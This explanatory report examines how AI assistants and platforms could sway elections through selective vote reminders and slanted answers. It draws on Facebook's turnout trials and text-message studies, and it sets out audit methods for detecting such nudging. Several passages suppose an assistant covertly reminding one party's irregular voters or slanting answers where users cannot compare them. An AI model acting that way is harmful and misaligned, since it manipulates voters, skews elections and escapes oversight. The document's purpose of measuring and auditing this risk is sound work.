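# Selective vote reminders and slanted answers from AI assistants and platforms: how many votes they could move and how an audit could detect them

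## What differential nudging is and how small effects become votes

Differential nudging means giving politically different groups of users different reminders, information or framing, intentionally or not, in a way that could change whether or how they vote. AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude can do it, and so can platforms, meaning the search engines, social networks and e-mail services that choose what each user sees. On election day, for example, an assistant could show one party's supporters a reminder that the polls are open and show the other party's supporters nothing about the election. Nobody would receive false information, but if the reminder brought a few extra people in every thousand to the polls, nearly all of them would support the same party.

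Differential nudging takes two forms. A selective reminder is a prompt to register or vote that only some users see, and it changes who votes. Framing is the choice of facts, order, tone and emphasis in an answer about parties, candidates or voting, and it mostly changes how people vote. Framing can also affect who votes, since an answer that dwells on long queues at polling stations might discourage a reader from voting.

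Some Americans already use chatbots in ways that could expose them to both slanted answers and selective reminders. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in October 2026 were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Two in five of that 8% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, and the same share wanted information about registration, polling places or postal voting, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report with fuller figures from the survey. Each group is therefore about 3% of adults. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described the same habit a month before the midterms. A slanted answer about a candidate can reach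 only people who ask about politics, but a reminder could reach anyone who opens the product. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

### Deliberate, accidental and uniform

A company can deliberately sort its users by their likely politics and choose which of them get a voting reminder. Software can also create such differences by accident. In 2012 Facebook meant to show its adult American users an election-day button for announcing that they were voting, but bugs may have kept it off millions of pages, as Micah Sifry reported in Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014). A Facebook spokesman told Sifry that the distribution was entirely random, in which case the bugs favoured neither party. A bug that affected only one make of phone, or only the Spanish version of an app, would not have been random.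 Nor would an automatic system that learned to show reminders to the people who tap on them most, if one party's supporters tap more. Such accidental differences would affect the count in the same way as planned ones.

A uniform reminder goes to every user, so it is not differential nudging, but it can still help the side that uses the product more. Sifry thought that an even-handed button in 2012 would probably have sent more Obama supporters than Romney supporters to the polls, because Facebook's users were disproportionately young and female. Ahead of the 2020 election, Scott Lucas used the same reasoning in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Voter Turnout Machine Could Be Trump’s Secret Weapon In 2020* to argue that the button might now help Trump, because Facebook's users had grown older. Both writers inferred the effect from who uses the site, without a measurement of how the button changed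 each party's turnout. Lucas did quote a Facebook post about 2010 which found Democrats on the site 3% less likely than Republicans to vote, but that figure compares the two groups' turnout and doesn't show how the button affected either group.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. A reminder to every ChatGPT user would therefore reach the younger group at about twice the rate and tend to help whichever party does better among them. To identify what the company did, an auditor must compare the two parties' supporters only among people who use the product. Comparing them across the whole population would mix the company's choices with people's own choices about whether to use the product.

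### Zittrain's argument and Hudak's reply

In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described how Facebook could deliberately tilt an election. In a 2010 experiment, a voting prompt on Facebook had slightly raised turnout, and the users who didn't receive it were chosen at random. Zittrain imagined Mark Zuckerberg favouring one candidate and instead withholding the prompt from users whose "likes" suggested that they favoured the other. In a close race, the extra votes could decide the result.

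Zittrain named this "digital gerrymandering". In the Harvard Law Review version of the argument, quoted in Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics*, the term refers to an intermediary presenting information selectively to meet its own agenda rather than to serve its users. Differential nudging is broader because it also includes unintended effects, such as those caused by a software bug.

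Zittrain then asked what would stop a company from doing this. The main safeguard he found was the fear that angry users would leave. That works when users can see what the company has done, as when Google altered its home page in January 2012 to protest against a copyright bill. But feeds and search results, he argued, "have no baseline", meaning that users have no standard version to compare with their own. The people with the best reason to complain about a selective reminder are those who did not get it, and they may never learn that it existed. Companies' terms of use already reserve the right to arrange feeds as they like, so a company could claim that it owed users no special notice.

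Differential nudging is even harder to detect in an AI assistant, which writes each answer afresh in a private conversation and usually words it differently each time, even when the question is the same. Two neighbours who compared their answers would see differences whether or not the company had slanted them, so they could not tell a slant from ordinary variation. A pattern would show only across many users from each group.

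Zittrain opposed a legal ban because, he argued, the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to present content. He preferred to entice companies into becoming "information fiduciaries", an idea he credited to Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, who compared such companies to doctors and lawyers. A fiduciary would give up any personalisation that serves its own ideology. It might also keep automatic audit trails of new uses of personal data, and would let users switch to an unpersonalised view. Companies would join voluntarily, perhaps in return for tax breaks or legal immunities.

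John Hudak of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote a short and mostly sympathetic reply, *Facebook, Elections, & Ethics* (2014). He accepted that the scenario was "technologically feasible" and went through the ethical questions, including whether executives of a listed company owe their shareholders some kind of electoral loyalty and whether the threat of a public reaction is a sufficient safeguard. His practical reservation was that fiduciary duties are "a big ask" of firms that owe their success to secret algorithms running on personal data.

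Both pieces describe what a company could do, and neither gives an example of a company doing it. Sifry, who was much more suspicious of Facebook, wrote that the firm was not using its button to remind only Democrats, though it had the technical means. Whether such a scheme could matter depends on how much a reminder affects the people who see it, which political scientists have been measuring for more than two decades.

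### How a turnout experiment works

In a get-out-the-vote experiment, researchers take a list of registered voters, contact some of them at random and leave the rest alone. After the election, they check the official voter files to see who voted. The difference in turnout between the two groups is the estimated effect of the contact.

The random choice matters because campaigns prefer to contact people who were likely to vote anyway. In *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, Gerber and Green (2016) write the difference in turnout between people a campaign contacted and people it didn't as the effect of the contact plus a selection bias. The selection bias is the difference in turnout the two groups would have had if nobody had contacted either. Randomly assigned groups differ only by chance before the contact, so on average the bias is zero. The voter files address a second problem, which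 is misreporting. Influential survey research had put the effect of campaign contact at about 10 percentage points, but it relied on people's own accounts of whether a campaign had contacted them and whether they had voted, and people who misreport one tend to misreport the other. Validated turnout, meaning voting as the official files record it, doesn't rely on these accounts.

Effects are measured in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. If turnout rises from 60% to 61%, it rises by 1 pp, a relative increase of about 1.7%. Writers often confuse the two. Zittrain's essay, for example, gives the 2010 Facebook effect as "0.39 percent" when the figure is 0.39 pp.

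Researchers seldom reach everyone they set out to contact. In a canvassing trial in Brownsville, Texas, which Gerber and Green describe, turnout was 33.3% among the 3,844 people in the control group and 34.9% among the 7,580 assigned to a visit. Canvassers spoke to only 22% of those assigned. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the message whether or not they received it. If the visits affected only the people canvassers spoke to, the effect on them was 1.6 divided by 0.22, or about 7 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 2 points in groups of this size, so the trial is more useful for illustrating the calculation than as evidence that canvassing raises turnout.

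A direct comparison between the people who opened the door and the control group would be misleading. *Getting Out the Vote* (Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun) notes that in one such trial, people who answered the door or the phone were older and had voted more often in the past than those who did not. Comparing users who noticed an assistant's reminder with users who did not would be misleading for the same reason.

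Mobilization efforts also have smaller effects in high-profile elections. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American field experiments and found effects 33% to 76% smaller in presidential and midterm elections than in primaries, local contests and other low-profile races. Ordinary mail raised turnout by 0.46 percentage points in low-profile races and 0.28 in high-profile ones. People who stay at home in a big election are harder to persuade to vote, and they have usually heard from several campaigns already, so one more message adds little. Many trials took place in low-profile elections, where effects are easier to detect, so their results will probably overstate what a reminder could do in a presidential race.

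Spillover, the effect of a message on people who did not receive it, can increase the number of votes moved. In Denver and Minneapolis in 2002, the political scientist David Nickerson had canvassers urge some residents to vote and others to recycle. Gerber and Green report that turnout was higher both among the people who heard the voting message and among their housemates.

### From an effect to a margin

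Gerber and Green report that commercial phone banks in Iowa and Michigan in 2002 produced about one additional vote for every 280 people they spoke to, an effect of 0.36 percentage points. That is a poor return for a campaign that pays for each call. But if a company could message its users at almost no cost, the same effect would produce about 3,600 additional votes per million people reached.

Extra votes matter to the result only through the margin, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. One extra supporter at the polls moves it by one vote. For reminders, the number of votes added to side A's margin is

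ΔM = N × u × (a × r<sub>A</sub> × e<sub>A</sub> × l<sub>A</sub> − b × r<sub>B</sub> × e<sub>B</sub> × l<sub>B</sub>)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔM | votes added to side A's margin over side B (negative if B gains) |
| N | number of eligible voters |
| u | share of them who use the product |
| a, b | shares of those users who lean to side A and to side B |
| r<sub>A</sub>, r<sub>B</sub> | share of each side's users who get the reminder |
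| e<sub>A</sub>, e<sub>B</sub> | effect of the reminder on their turnout, as a fraction (0.28 pp is 0.0028) |
| l<sub>A</sub>, l<sub>B</sub> | net loyalty: of the extra voters from a side, the share who vote for it minus the share who vote for the other |

The formula includes net loyalty because a party's supporters do not all vote for it. If 92% of the extra voters from side A choose A and 6% choose B, then l<sub>A</sub> is 0.86, and a hundred extra voters add 86 votes to A's margin over B. The terms r and e must refer to the same group of people. If r counts everyone the company sent the reminder to, e must be an intent-to-treat effect; if r counts only people who saw it, e must be the effect on those who saw it. Multiplying an intent-to-treat effect by the share who saw the message would discount twice for the people who did not see it. The formula omits spillover, which would need its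 own term.

If the reminder is uniform and works equally well on both sides, r, e and l are the same for each, and the formula simplifies to N × u × r × e × l × (a − b). The margin then moves only if the user base leans to one side. If the company reminds side A alone, a − b becomes a, which is usually far larger. According to Lucas, Facebook told advertisers in 2016 that 68.2 million of its American users were liberal and 54.2 million conservative. On those figures, if moderates split evenly, a reminder to liberals alone would have moved the margin nearly five times as far as a reminder to everybody.

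Persuasion needs a shorter formula, with a factor of two, because a voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other:

ΔM = 2 × N × v × s

Here v is the share of eligible voters who will vote and who receive slanted answers. Among those people, s is the share the answers move from B to A minus the share they move from A to B. A voter won over from a minor party, or from leaving that line of the ballot blank, counts once. Because the ballot is secret, researchers can't check s against official records the way they check turnout against voter files, so they estimate it from what people tell them about their intentions.

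Researchers can get u, a and b from surveys and estimate e and s from experiments. The company controls the shares that define a selective reminder, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, and any slant in the answers. Outsiders can look for these in four ways. An auditor can run test accounts, or sock puppets, that imitate users of a given kind and record what a platform shows them. An auditor can also use simulated voters, scripted or AI-driven, which talk to an assistant under a stated or implied political identity, and compare the answers they get. In a volunteer panel, real users let researchers record what a platform or assistant shows them. With record access, auditors inspect the company's own logs, settings or experiment data, under a law or by agreement.

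## Facebook's Election Day message, 2010 and 2012

University researchers and Facebook staff ran two trials, in 2010 and 2012, that measured how much Facebook's reminder raised validated turnout. The trials provide values for e, the effect of a reminder, and a first estimate of spillover, which the formula for reminders leaves out.

### The 2010 trial

According to the Press Herald, Facebook was already urging its users to vote when James Fowler, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, persuaded the company to leave a small share of them out of the effort. The trial included every American user aged 18 or over who opened the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the midterm elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results for three randomly chosen groups.

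| Group | Users | Top of the news feed | Turnout compared with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with faces | 60,055,176 | Encouragement to vote, polling-place link, "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had | +0.39 pp (standard error 0.17) |
| Message without faces | 611,044 | The same, without the friends | 0.00 pp (standard error 0.28) |
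| No message | 613,096 | Nothing about the election | n/a |

The researchers determined who had voted by comparing users' names and birth dates with the voter files of 13 states, which hold about 40% of the country's registered voters. They matched 6.3 million users. *Essays in American Political Behavior*, Bond's doctoral dissertation (2013), explains that they protected privacy by deliberately introducing errors, so that each voter had a 5% chance of being recorded as an abstainer, and vice versa. These errors shrink a measured difference in turnout by about a tenth unless the analysis corrects for them.

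With a standard error of 0.17, the 95% interval for the effect of the message with faces is roughly 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the published figure. Bond's dissertation reports a standard error of 0.19 for the same comparison, which would bring the lower end of the interval almost to zero.

The message without faces produced no measurable change in turnout, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to +0.55 pp, so an effect as large as 0.39 pp is still possible. A direct comparison of the two messages gives better evidence that the faces mattered, with turnout 0.39 pp higher with faces than without (standard error 0.17). A bare information notice may therefore do nothing, though one trial isn't enough to be sure. An assistant that tells a user the polls are open would be sending something close to the bare notice, since it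 normally has no friends' faces to show. Trials of plain text-message reminders are a closer guide to its likely effect.

The faces had a much clearer effect on clicks, raising the share of users who pressed "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%. *Using Exposure Mappings as Side Information in Experiments with Interference* (2018) confirms a difference of about 2 points without assuming anything about how users influenced one another. But clicks are a poor measure of voting. In Bond's matched data, about half of the people recorded in the files as voting had seen the button and not pressed it, and 13% of those who pressed it were recorded as not voting, some of them because of the deliberate errors.

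### How 0.39 points became 340,000 votes

The direct estimate multiplies an effect of 0.0039 by 6.3 million matched users, which gives about 25,000 votes. The 13 states hold 40% of registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 gives roughly 60,000 votes for the whole country. This leaves out votes from users whom the researchers couldn't match, for example because they had registered under a different form of their name.

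The published estimate is 340,000 additional votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population, but larger figures have been reported. Fowler told the Press Herald that the true total, including friends, was "probably closer to a million people", and Nextgov's *Can Facebook's 'I Voted' Button Really Skew an Election?* (2014) reported that Facebook believed it had added more than 600,000 votes. The trial did not measure whether the message affected unmatched users, who might account for the difference.

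Most of the 340,000 votes are indirect, meaning they came from friends of people who saw the message. Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook and called the top fifth "close", which gave the average user about ten close friends. Turnout was 0.224 pp higher for each close friend who had seen the message with faces, compared with people whose close friend had seen no message. Multiplying by the number of close friends gave about 1.8 pp per user, or about 280,000 votes across all users. More distant friends had no detectable effect on turnout.

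This figure depends on stronger assumptions than the direct one. The first is that each additional friend who sees the message adds the same effect, which is assumed when the effect of one friend is multiplied by the number of friends. About 99% of users saw one of the two messages, so someone with ten close friends had roughly a one in ten chance of having any close friend in the no-message group, and less than a one in 200 chance of having two. The data can therefore show what happens when one friend in ten misses the message, but almost nothing about what happens when all ten do.

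The definition of a close friend matters too. Bond and colleagues say they set the cut-off "arbitrarily", and it includes exactly the two tenths of friendships in which the estimated effect on voting was distinguishable from chance. Even there, the estimate of 0.224 was only slightly above the range they would expect if the message had no effect (−0.181 to 0.174).

Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, criticised how Bond and colleagues calculated that range. Bond and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the record of who had received the message to estimate what chance alone would produce. This procedure is exact only if the message affected nobody, including the people who saw it, but they wanted to test for spillover while allowing for a direct effect. Athey and colleagues calculated that in simple cases a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the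 time could give one up to 20% of the time. Their criticism weakens the evidence for spillover but does not show that there was none. Spillover remains plausible because friends could see each other's clicks and talk about voting face to face, and Nickerson's canvassing trials had also found it.

### The 2012 trial

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election but separated two parts of the message. A banner at the top of the page showed the reminder, the polling-place link, the button and up to four friends who had voted. Feed stories about friends who had clicked the button appeared among the other posts in a user's feed. Facebook assigned 96% of users to both, 2% to the banner alone, 1% to the feed stories alone and 1% to neither.

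The researchers matched 15.1 million users to the voter files of the same 13 states. About a third of these users didn't log in on election day, but the researchers kept them in the analysis. Facebook had also sent the banner group phone notifications, which brought additional people to the site, so comparing only those who logged in would have been misleading. The result is an intent-to-treat effect, diluted by the users who saw nothing. Late delivery may have diluted it further, since UtahPolicy's *Facebook Messed With Voter Turnout in 2012* reports that the button appeared only late in the afternoon for some users.

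Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. That difference of 0.17 pp has a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.40, so chance could explain it. Jones and colleagues then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. Past voting predicts future voting well, so the adjustment removes some of the noise and corrects for chance differences between the groups. The estimate rose to 0.24 pp, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The adjustment is standard, but the evidence would be stronger if the result had been distinguishable from zero without it. Rescaled to the people who logged in, the effect was 0.35 pp, close to the 2010 figure. Neither the banner nor the feed stories had a clear effect when the researchers estimated them separately.

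The totals are calculated as before. An effect of 0.0024 on 14.5 million treated and matched users, divided by 0.40, gives about 90,000 direct votes. For the indirect votes, Jones and colleagues counted only the top tenth of friendships as close, about five per person, and found that each such friend assigned to the banner raised turnout by 0.10 pp. The feed stories produced no measurable spillover. Five friends at 0.10 pp each give an indirect effect of about 0.5 pp per user, or about 180,000 votes when scaled up the same way. The indirect effect in 2010 was 1.8 pp per user. The elections and the populations differed, but a gap that wide is another reason to treat the spillover estimates as rough.

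The small untreated group limited the precision in both years. The 2012 comparison had 14.5 million treated people and only 150,139 untreated ones, so adding ten million treated people would have improved the precision almost not at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 percentage points, a trial with two equal groups and turnout near 50% would need about 260,000 people in each group, all matched to voter files. Facebook could manage this by withholding a message from 1% of its users. Outsiders cannot withhold a platform's message from anyone, and a company that reminds everybody has no untreated group with which to measure the effect.

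### Whether a uniform message favours one side

A message that everyone receives can still shift the margin if it works better on one party's supporters. Fowler told Live Science (*Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*) that the 2010 message had an equally strong effect on liberals and conservatives. For votes, however, the trial included too few people with known politics to detect anything but a large difference. Fewer than 1% of users stated their politics on their profiles, and Bond's dissertation puts the matched no-message group at 63,095 people. If those people described themselves at the same rate as other users, the group contained about 250 liberals and 300 conservatives. The effects on the two sides would have had to differ by about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

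In the dissertation, Bond broke down the results for clicks by age, sex, education and other traits, but the matched sample was too small to do the same for votes. Adding friends' faces raised "I Voted" clicks by 1.2 pp among users aged 18 to 24 and by 4.7 pp among those aged 50 and over. For clicks on the polling-place link, the effect was nearly eight times as large in the older group. Men and women responded about equally. Bond, Settle and colleagues later published a version of this analysis in *Social Endorsement Cues and Political Participation* (2017).

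The direction of any partisan effect in 2010 remains unknown. Older users in Bond's data were more conservative. If votes followed the same pattern as clicks, the message would have worked better on a more conservative group, offsetting some of the advantage that Democrats could expect from Facebook's young user base. But there is no good evidence that votes followed that pattern. Likely voters responded more strongly than unlikely voters in their clicks, yet Bond found no difference in the message's effect on the two groups' turnout.

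Facebook's data could have supported a better test. In another chapter, Bond estimated the ideology of 6.2 million users from the political pages they had "liked". The method also scored members of Congress, and those scores correlated at 0.94 with a standard measure based on roll-call votes. The sorting by "likes" that Zittrain imagined was therefore technically possible by 2012, although Bond used it for research, not to choose who got a reminder. He also found that the ideologies of Facebook friends correlated at 0.69, and more strongly among friends who interacted often. If only one side received a reminder, most of any spillover to friends would probably stay on that side and add to the shift in the margin.

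### Facebook's reminders since 2012

In 2014 Facebook extended the button to elections around the world, including the European Parliament elections, the Scottish independence referendum and national votes in Brazil and Indonesia, according to the BBC. For that November's US midterms, a company spokesman said that everyone, roughly 100 million people, would see the same message, as *Facebook Has Its Own Get Out the Vote Message* (2014) reported. Facebook had experimented with different versions in earlier years. Showing everyone the same message addressed the worry about selective treatment, but it left no untreated group for estimating how many votes the message added.

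Facebook ran its first nationwide registration drive in September 2016, showing users aged 18 and over a "Register Now" button for four days (Fortune, 2016). By October, election officials in nine states had credited the reminder with increasing registration, according to a second Fortune report (2016). But registrations usually rise as deadlines approach, and without a control group the officials could not separate the reminder's effect from that rise. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) describes three field experiments in which paid ads failed to increase registration. Those results don't show that Facebook's button failed, because an ad is easier to overlook than a notice from the platform at the top of the page.

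*Facebook's Voter Button decided an election* (Grassegger, 2018) reported that some users in Iceland saw the voter button on the day of the October 2017 parliamentary election and others did not. Nobody can work out how this uneven delivery affected the result without also knowing how Facebook chose the recipients and whether they leaned towards one party.

No comparable trial seems to have been published since. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) say they know of only two published studies of a platform's own messages, those of 2010 and 2012. Facebook employees co-wrote both, and no independent team has repeated them. The paper also includes screenshots of reminders that Facebook and Instagram sent in 2024.

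Epstein and colleagues instead built a simulated Facebook and recruited 534 Americans online. Half of them saw three reminders about a fictitious special election. The number who said they would vote in it rose from 141 to 162 out of 267 in the reminder group and from 146 to 156 out of 267 in the control group, so the reminders added about 4 percentage points to stated intentions. Epstein and colleagues report the difference between the groups as highly significant, but their test compares percentage increases. Their other statistics imply that 26 people switched to "yes" and 5 switched away from it in the reminder group, against 15 and 5 in the control group. The 4-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and chance could explain it. They also extrapolate to between 2 and 3 million extra votes in a national election, around ten times the 2012 estimate of 270,000,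 which came from official voting records.

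## Vote reminders sent by text message and by a chatbot

Text-message reminders resemble what an AI assistant could send. They usually give the election date and a line of encouragement, and sometimes a polling place. Researchers have tested them on millions of people in the United States and four Nordic countries.

### The 2018 trial of seven million people

Katherine Haenschen of Northeastern University and her colleagues ran the largest published text-message trial at the 2018 US midterms with Vote.org, a non-profit that registers and mobilises voters. The trial covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states, which is more people than all other published text-message trials combined, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The texts raised validated turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra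 voters per thousand people, almost exactly the same effect as Facebook's message in 2012.

Mann and Haenschen's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* describes the programme in a series of evaluation memos. Vote.org chose to text people of colour and unmarried women who had no previous contact with it. Both groups lean towards the Democrats, so most of the extra votes probably went to that party, even though the standard texts were nonpartisan.

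The average effect understates the effect of a text that reaches the right person. A data vendor matched names to phone numbers, and some of the matches were doubtful. The average effect on in-person voting reported in the memos is 0.26 points, which rises to 0.42 when the doubtful numbers and the texts that promoted only early voting are excluded. Few of an assistant's reminders would go to the wrong person because it sends them to known accounts.

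Texts about voting on election day raised turnout by 0.28 points in the 13 states with widespread early voting, while texts that promoted only early voting had no detectable effect. Haenschen told Northeastern Global News that the early-voting texts led the same number of people to vote sooner. In another test, one or two late texts saying when and where to vote raised turnout among recipients in four states by 0.41 points. This suggests that bare information can raise turnout, although Facebook's message without faces had no measurable effect in 2010.

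The evidence on wording is less consistent. Vote.org's standard series gave the election date, urged people to join the millions who were voting and then gave a polling place. An alternative thanked recipients for being registered and reminded them that whether they voted was public record. In the same test, the alternative raised turnout by 0.50 points and the standard series by 0.11. But in Mississippi's run-off three weeks later, the two did equally well. The standard series raised turnout by 0.10 to 0.50 points across four tests at the November election, so chance and the choice of voters may matter as much as the wording.

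Vote.org also texted people who had already used its online tools, for example to register or request a postal ballot. This is closer to the position of an AI assistant, which would be reminding its own users. Mann (2019), in *2018 November election warm sms program evaluation*, analysed texts to about 1.8 million of these people. The estimated increase in turnout was 0.24 percentage points in states with in-person voting, no larger than among strangers. In the three states that post a ballot to every voter, it was 0.75 points, but this estimate was only marginally significant.

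Two of the texts to these subscribers differed only in how they provided polling-place details. The one with a link raised turnout by 0.30 points, and the one that offered the details to anyone who replied raised it by 0.49. Mann had expected the need to reply to weaken the effect. Asking recipients to mobilise their friends, one of the better approaches with strangers, had no significant effect on subscribers in these states. Mann suggests that people who have already used a voting website need practical information more than motivation.

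Reminders mainly affect people who might otherwise stay at home. In the 2018 programme, texts did not raise turnout among voters with a turnout score of 70 to 80 out of 100 in a commercial model. A company that wanted to help one side would therefore gain most by reminding that side's irregular voters.

Texting can also raise turnout outside Democratic-leaning groups. In *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters*, Shaw, Dun and Heise tested several kinds of contact on evangelical Christians with middling voting records in three contested California districts in 2018, and found that texting significantly raised their turnout.

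### Why the first trials found larger effects

Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss published the first well-known trial in 2009. They recruited people who had just registered, given a mobile number and agreed to receive a reminder. A text the day before the election raised their turnout by 3.0 points, twelve times the effect in the 2018 trial. Dale and Strauss's explanation, which they called the noticeable reminder theory, was that registered voters generally intend to vote but some forget or run out of time, so a message only needs to catch their attention. According to this theory, e-mails and leaflets do little because people overlook them.

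The theory implies that the form of an assistant's reminder matters. A notification on a phone's lock screen is about as hard to miss as a text. A sentence about the election at the end of a recipe is easier to skip, so its effect might be closer to an e-mail's.

Later trials found smaller effects, with one exception. In two tests in one California county, texts raised turnout by 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points among people who had not asked for them. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues ran four trials in Denmark with more than 300,000 voters and found effects from 0.33 to 1.82 points, with a pooled effect of 0.74. The largest effect came from a trial aimed at people under 30, and the smallest from a sample of all ages. The wording of the texts generally made no significant difference.

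The exception is Norway, where researchers texted about 131,000 people around the 2015 local elections. Turnout rose by 4.6 points among native Norwegians under 30 and by nearly 3 points among immigrants who had just become eligible to vote. Even among native Norwegians aged 30 and over, 73% of whom voted, it rose by almost a point. The researchers pointed out that Norwegian parties seldom text voters, so a message stands out, but novelty cannot be the whole explanation. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) covers what was, as far as the researchers knew, the first text campaign of this kind in Finland. Reminders sent to 18- to 29-year-olds before the 2022 county elections raised turnout by only 0.9 points, from 30.8%. The texts came from the Ministry of Justice, and the most neutral wording had the largest effect.

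The most precise Nordic estimate is also the smallest. Before the European Parliament election of May 2019, researchers at Uppsala University texted vote reminders to 250,000 Swedes chosen at random from a pool of 3.2 million and used the rest as a control group. The reminders raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.48. Earlier trials, weighted by their precision, had averaged about 0.8 points.

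Part of this decline comes from who received the messages. Dale and Strauss texted people who had made the effort to register and had agreed to a reminder. Several later trials chose young people, whose turnout is lower and so has more room to rise. The Swedish sample, by contrast, included people aged 18 to 75.

Selective publication probably explains some of the rest. A trial with 5,000 people in each group and turnout near 50% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so only an estimate of about 2 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 points, every significant positive result from such a trial would exaggerate it at least sixfold. When researchers and journals favour significant results, the small trials that get published are disproportionately those that overestimated the effect by chance. The Swedish researchers registered their plan in advance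 and noted that many earlier researchers had not. For a general population, an effect of 0.2 to 0.5 points is therefore a safer assumption than the earlier averages.

### Resistbot

The closest experiment to an assistant's reminder used Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people send messages to their elected representatives. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, compared users whom the chatbot reminded to vote with users who got no reminder. The treatment was a simple prompt with information about polling places and their opening hours. It raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Unpublished trials by Resistbot in 2018 found smaller but statistically significant increases.

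Mann wanted to know whether a conversation with a computer would work better than other impersonal contact, which has little or no effect on turnout according to the research literature. People often respond to chatbots much as they do to other people, so a chatbot's reminder might feel more personal than a leaflet. But comparing reminded and unreminded users measures the combined effect of the reminder and its conversational format. To isolate the effect of the format, a trial would also need a group that received the same words as an ordinary text message.

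Resistbot's users differed from those of a general assistant. The service became known in 2017 for turning angry texts about Donald Trump into faxes to Congress, and its makers called it the robot of the resistance. Its users had already chosen to take part in politics and expected political messages from it, whereas someone who uses an assistant to write e-mails or plan meals might ignore a voting reminder or find it intrusive. But politically active people often vote without prompting, which leaves less room for a reminder to help. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the 1.8-point effect could be too high or too low an estimate for a general assistant.

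The users' politics also affect the margin. Resistbot could send the same reminder to all its users and still help mainly one side, because so many of them opposed Trump. In the formula for reminders, a − b would be almost as large as a.

The effect was probably this large mainly because of the election, which appears to have been Wisconsin's Supreme Court contest of April 2019, since the paper cites news coverage of that race. Fewer people vote in a spring court election than in a midterm, and many who stay home would vote if they remembered it. The smaller effects in 2018 fit this explanation. Mann and Haenschen found that effects were 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections. That reduction would bring 1.8 points down to roughly 0.4 to 1.2, but this is only a rough guide because the percentages come from other kinds of contact.

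Resistbot had an interest in a favourable result. It supplied the data and paid Mann less than $2,500 to analyse them and write a memo for its funders. His contract guaranteed his right to publish his findings, and the company did not review the manuscript. He also made the data and code public so others can check the analysis. These arrangements help protect the published result from company influence, but they do less to prevent selection beforehand, since a company can choose which of its experiments to hand over.

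No one appears to have published a randomised trial of voting reminders from a modern assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but campaigns already use the technology. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the organisations Defend Our Courts and Convos used an AI assistant to text voters they had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the assistant offered to answer questions about the record of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and was meant to help her. Taylor won, but her victory alone is not evidence that the texts worked.

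### Effects on other people in the household

Hirvonen and colleagues report that earlier studies, including *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, 2017), estimated spillover within households at 30% to 60% of the direct effect. In Hirvonen and colleagues' own Finnish trial, spillover exceeded 100%. In one version of the analysis, the text raised turnout by 1.4 percentage points for each housemate, compared with 0.9 for the young person who received it. It would be odd if a text routinely raised turnout more among people who never saw it than among recipients. With roughly 40,000 housemates in the comparison, chance could shift the estimate by about a point in either direction.

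The much larger Swedish trial found a spillover of 0.15 points for each additional household member who received the text, about half the direct effect. The interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34, so even this trial could not rule out zero. It found no spillover to colleagues, and the data were precise enough to rule out an effect as small as 0.1 points.

In the Swedish study, people who were unlikely to vote turned out less when a housemate received the text. Their turnout fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, and by 0.9 points when the text arrived at lunchtime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that some recipients who already planned to vote went early and alone instead of taking their family along on election day. This explanation fits the finding that evening texts, which arrived when families were more likely to be together, did not have the same effect. But the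 researchers had no records of who voted early, and called their interpretation speculative.

An assistant's reminder would usually reach one person in private, at any hour, so its spillover could be larger or smaller. For a general population, it is reasonable to assume that the spillover to one housemate is at most half the direct effect, though the best data are also compatible with no spillover.

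### Social pressure and high-profile elections

The largest effects of impersonal contact come from mail that applies social pressure. In Michigan's August 2006 primary, researchers sent some households a letter showing their own voting records and others a letter that also showed their neighbours' records. The first letter raised turnout by 4.8 percentage points and the second by 8.1, more than ten times the effect of an average piece of non-partisan mail. An assistant could in principle say something similar, but a threat to tell the neighbours would attract complaints and screenshots, which a company hoping to act unnoticed would want to avoid.

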